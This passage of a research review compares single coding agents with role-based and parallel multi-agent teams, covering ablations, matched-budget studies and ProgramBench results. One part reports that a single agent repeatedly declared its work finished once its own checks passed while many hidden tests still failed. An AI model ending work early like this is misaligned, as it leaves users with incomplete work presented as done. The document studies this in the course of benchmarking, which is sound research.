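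The paper describes no single-agent run of its own, so its comparison changes the harness, one of the models and probably the budget as well as the team structure. The comparison also includes no costs. Benkovich and Valkov resumed some interrupted runs from partial work, which gave the agents another chance at those tasks. They did not tune the system for the benchmark, but after unrelated failures in automated checks derailed runs, they told the agents to give such failures low priority.

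Single agents have since moved far ahead. The Agyn paper mentions that mini-SWE-agent reached 74.2% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. By September 2026 the same minimal harness scored 97% with Claude Opus 5, so seven months of better models raised scores far more than the team did.

### Merging four roles into one agent

*Exemplar2VQA* (Ying, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its system produces training questions about space, such as which object stands to the left of the sofa, and its agents write Python scripts that compute the answers from the measurements of a simulated room. An architect turns an example question into a template, a coder writes the script, a reviewer diagnoses its errors and a refiner repairs it. A second group with the same roles writes scripts that move a camera around the room. All the agents use the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

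In the ablation, Ying and colleagues merged the roles step by step and tested each version on 100 examples. Merged roles shared one context. A script counted as a success only if its final output was correct.

| Agents | Question scripts | Camera scripts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all four roles | 34% | 60% |
| Architect; coder, reviewer and refiner merged | 72% | 74% |
| Architect; coder; reviewer and refiner merged | 85% | 80% |
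| Four separate agents | 92% | 84% |

This is a better design than MetaGPT's ablation, which removed duties along with agents. The versions here all keep the same four duties and differ in which duties share a context. Role contamination would produce this pattern. Giving the architect its own context accounts for 38 of the 58 points on question scripts. Ying and colleagues attribute the single agent's failures to "cognitive overload".

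The ablation doesn't control for the number of model calls, however. Four separate agents need at least four calls if a script has to be repaired, and the paper doesn't report how many calls the merged agent made or how often it could retry. According to the error analysis, about 31 of the single agent's 66 failed question scripts produced none of the expected questions, 20 crashed and 15 produced wrong ones. A harness can detect a crash or an empty output without knowing the right answer, so more rounds of repair might have rescued many of the 51 scripts that failed in those two ways, which makes the missing call counts a serious gap. The four-agent team failed only eight times, and about three of those failures were wrong questions.

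The choice of model also matters. With a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, the four-agent team succeeded on 48% of question scripts and 56% of camera scripts, which is better than the larger model working alone on the question scripts and slightly worse on the camera scripts. A small model that struggles to keep four duties apart may need separate contexts, but Ying and colleagues did not test whether a stronger model does.

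### Equal calls and equal tokens

The cleanest comparisons with a matched budget mostly concern mathematics and question answering. Yang and colleagues, who deleted the roles from a working team in their study, describe one by Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) that held the total number of model calls fixed. In that comparison, an evolved team of planner, executor and critic did no better than an evolved single agent. Yang and colleagues also compared their own team with a single agent on the same budget and report that this comparison "cuts both ways", though the two sets of results came from separate runs.

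Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Their argument uses the data processing inequality. Suppose a planner reads material *X* and writes a handoff *M*, and a coder who sees only *M* produces an answer *A*. Then

$$I(X;A) \le I(X;M)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The answer cannot contain more information about the original material than the handoff did. If the tennis club's planner leaves out the rule against overlapping bookings, the coder has no way to recover it from the handoff. A single agent that reads everything avoids this loss. Tran and Kiela report that once they equalise the computation, single agents match or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts.

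The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, which defenders of roles dispute. Du and colleagues' experiments with long prompts support the defenders. A real reviewer may believe the coder's excuses for a shortcut, though an ideal one would lose nothing by seeing them. The inequality also matters less when the second agent can read the original material itself, as a reviewer with access to the requirements and the code can.

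Self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common, is another fair baseline for a team. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, automatically designed teams consistently did worse than self-consistency on both standard reasoning questions and a web research benchmark, at up to ten times the cost. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* reports the opposite. With equal computing budgets, agents that debate their answers beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents, which merges several models' answers, beat it by 2.7. Self-consistency also stopped improving sooner as the budget grew.

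Neither of those winning methods uses job roles. The debating agents all attempt the same question, and mixture-of-agents adds a step that combines their attempts. These results show that several agents can sometimes make good use of a fixed budget, but they provide little evidence about whether giving agents roles such as architect helps.

### Splitting the work into pieces

Many recent studies of coding teams test parallel teams, in which agents do the same kind of work on different parts of a program. Role-based teams instead divide work on the same program by type, such as design and review. Parallel teams can save time even if no agent specialises, but they risk the conflicting decisions that Cognition warned about.

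*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested dividing work among parallel agents on tasks big enough to split. In the benchmark NL2Repo, an agent writes a Python library from a specification. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, either alone or with permission to start subagents on the same model.

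| | NL2Repo, single agent | NL2Repo, team | ProgramBench, single agent | ProgramBench, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 67.7% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Cost per task | $3.02 | $11.56 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| Time | 27 min | 19 min | 39 min | 40 min |
| Tests passed after spending $3 | 67.1% | 31.5% | 67.6% | 0% |

The team finished slightly ahead on both benchmarks, at more than three times the cost. Two runs of the same set-up on one ProgramBench task typically differed by about seven points, so gaps this small mean little on any single task. At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team. The last row is harsh on the team, because after $3 it had not yet assembled its pieces into a working program. A team given a $3 limit from the start might have planned differently.

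#### An agent that stops too early

On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, the team beat the single agent by a larger average margin, 8.8 points. Lyu and colleagues read 17 of the single agent's runs by hand and found that each time it stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. On a task to rebuild the database tool atlas, it stopped with 47% of the tests passing, while the team reached 77%.

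They then added one instruction to the single agent's prompt, telling it to explore the original program's whole interface first and check every recorded behaviour before finishing. The agent then reached 75% on atlas. Across the hard tasks, the instruction added 6.7 points on average and raised the cost by 50%, whereas the team raised it by 275%. The instruction's median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the team, so most of its benefit came from a few tasks.

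An equal budget therefore means little if the single agent leaves most of it unspent. To avoid this, Lyu and colleagues gave a single agent and a team three hard tasks and told them to keep going whenever they stopped. The single agent led early at equal cost. The team later overtook it clearly on one task and by an insignificant margin on another, but stayed behind on the third.

They also tested whether the single agent's long history was holding it back, by clearing its context every three hours and letting it continue from its own code. In all six comparisons, the agent with a cleared context improved faster during the first hour than one that resumed its old conversation, but in five of them the two finished with similar scores. A new team starting from the same code raised the score sooner than the fresh single sessions did, but no further at equal cost. Much of the subagents' contribution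 at that stage seems to have come from their empty contexts, which a single agent can also have.

The fresh sessions did not close the gap on every task. On delta, a program for viewing changes between files, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team spread its code over 22. Lyu and colleagues think the team's cleaner structure may explain part of its remaining lead. They did not test this by varying the structure, so a single agent told to write modules might have done as well.

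#### Delegating by stage

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) test something closer to a division by role. A lead agent on GPT-5.6 delegates planning, implementation, verification or all three to workers, depending on the experimental condition. When the lead delegates only planning, it writes and checks the code itself. They ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks three times.

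Teams of strong models beat the single agent, but they cost three to seven times as much. Samway and colleagues deliberately did not match budgets. They divided the points gained over the single agent by the extra money spent:

$$\eta = \frac{R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{solo}}}{C_{\text{team}} - C_{\text{solo}}}$$

Here *R* is the average score and *C* is the total cost. Delegating planning alone raised the score by 3.8 points per extra $100, compared with 1.4 for delegating every stage, although the two kinds of team scored about the same. Delegating any other single stage raised it by at most 2.4 points per extra $100.

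Planning on this benchmark largely means running the original program to find out how it behaves, which Lyu and colleagues' extra instruction also told the single agent to do. Samway and colleagues' single agent made only about 20 tool calls per task, while the teams made 44 to 140. They did not test a single agent that used the team's budget to explore, so part of the planners' value may come from exploration that a more persistent agent could do alone.

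Separate planners still have a practical advantage because they can run on a cheap model. With the strongest model, Sol, as lead and the cheapest, Luna, as planners, the team got 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its extra cost. When Luna workers wrote code, the team scored below the single Sol agent. A team with sixteen Luna planners came within 1.4 points of a five-agent all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Adding more than four implementers or verifiers brought no further gain. These results fit Cognition's advice that extra agents should contribute information and leave the writing to one agent.

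Planning loses its advantage when there is little left to discover. On Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the file layout, function stubs and tests, delegating the implementation worked best. Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. Samway and colleagues ran their models at medium reasoning effort and Lyu and colleagues used a higher setting, so the single agent in the first study may have left more to find even on easy tasks.

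### Do better models remove the advantage?

If a team mainly compensates for a model's weaknesses, its advantage should shrink as models improve. Gao and colleagues argue that this is happening. They reran the original papers' comparisons for three multi-agent systems with Gemini 2.0 Flash. MetaGPT's gain on HumanEval, for example, fell to 3.0 points.

That example is weaker than it looks. Gao and colleagues give the original gain as 10.7 points, but the scores they print beside it, 67.0% and 87.7%, differ by 20.7. The 87.7% is also the score Hong and colleagues reported for MBPP, not HumanEval. Once a script extracted GPT-4's code properly, MetaGPT led by only about five points on HumanEval, and a fall from five points to three shows very little.

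The appendix has better evidence because it compares a single agent with a team of an analyst and a coder, both using the same model. Its win and loss counts let readers calculate how many problems each solved on DS-1000 and on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks.

| Model | DS-1000, single agent | DS-1000, team | BigCodeBench, single agent | BigCodeBench, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
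| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 25.3% | 34.6% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.0% | 47.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26.1% | 35.6% | 38.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.2% | 44.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 47.3% | 50.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9% | 62.3% | 47.4% | 46.0% |

On DS-1000, the four weaker models gained 10 to 23 points from the team, and the two stronger ones lost a little. On BigCodeBench, the team did worse with every model, especially the weaker ones. Gao and colleagues cut off the analyst's message partway and found that only about the first quarter of it affected accuracy. Stronger models did nearly as well without the message. In the failures they examined, the analyst and reviewer sometimes overwhelmed the coder with unnecessary edge cases.

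These comparisons don't match budgets. On DS-1000 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team wrote about nine times as many tokens as the single agent. MetaGPT did much worse than the simpler team. With GPT-4o, it solved 79% of HumanEval problems, against 93% for the single agent, and 17% of DS-1000 problems, against 50%. Gao and colleagues also report that a single agent beat ChatDev and MetaGPT on 30 small software projects, but the single agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the teams' results came from older recordings, so that comparison mostly measures the difference between models.

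#### A threshold that depends on the task

Kim, Gu and colleagues ran a larger controlled study in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). (This is not the Kim behind TeamBench.) Across 260 configurations and six benchmarks, they varied only the model and how the agents coordinated, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. The single agent's own score was the most reliable predictor of whether coordination would help. Above a certain score, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of further tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

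This is the strongest evidence, including on software tasks, for the view that teams stop helping once models are capable enough. The fitted model predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size, and explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. Part of the pattern also comes from how gains are measured. An agent that already solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most five points from a team, and lucky or unlucky single-agent runs can distort the comparison, as they can in TeamBench.

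This kind of threshold depends on both the model and the task, so with a better model, teams may still help, but on harder tasks. Gao and colleagues' results on 60 problems from a mathematics competition are consistent with this. GPT-3.5 solved none alone and one with a team of debating agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 15 to 23, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 53 to 55. The team helped most when the problems were neither far too hard nor easy for the model. The numbers are small, and these teams had no coding roles.

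Lyu and colleagues' results across three generations of GPT models give no clear answer for software. On the 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, the team's average gain fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The newest single agent also worked twice as long before stopping as the oldest did. But on the ten of those tasks that were in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 and then 8.4 points. Results differed by about seven points between runs, so neither trend is reliable.

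### The conditions that favour each side

A single agent is most likely to match a team when the whole job fits comfortably in one context, the agent can check its work well, and something makes it keep checking. The tennis club's booking site probably meets these conditions. If the agent had to write and run a test with two simultaneous bookings before it could finish, the club would have much less need for a separate tester. The case for a single agent is stronger still if the club cares mainly about cost.

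A team is more likely to help when a job involves a lot of independent discovery, as in ProgramBench, and the lead can delegate that discovery to cheaper models. It may also be worth paying for when a deadline matters more than money, provided that the parts of the program can work before they are joined. Fresh contexts help over many hours of work, though a single agent that restarts from its own files gets much of that benefit.

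Dividing work by job role helps only if the duties would interfere with one another in a single agent badly enough to outweigh what is lost in handoffs. Exemplar2VQA suggests that this can happen with a small model, although unequal numbers of calls may inflate the effect. It is unknown whether this also happens with current leading models, because neither Agyn nor the parallel-team studies had one agent do the architect's, engineer's and reviewer's work in sequence on a team's budget.
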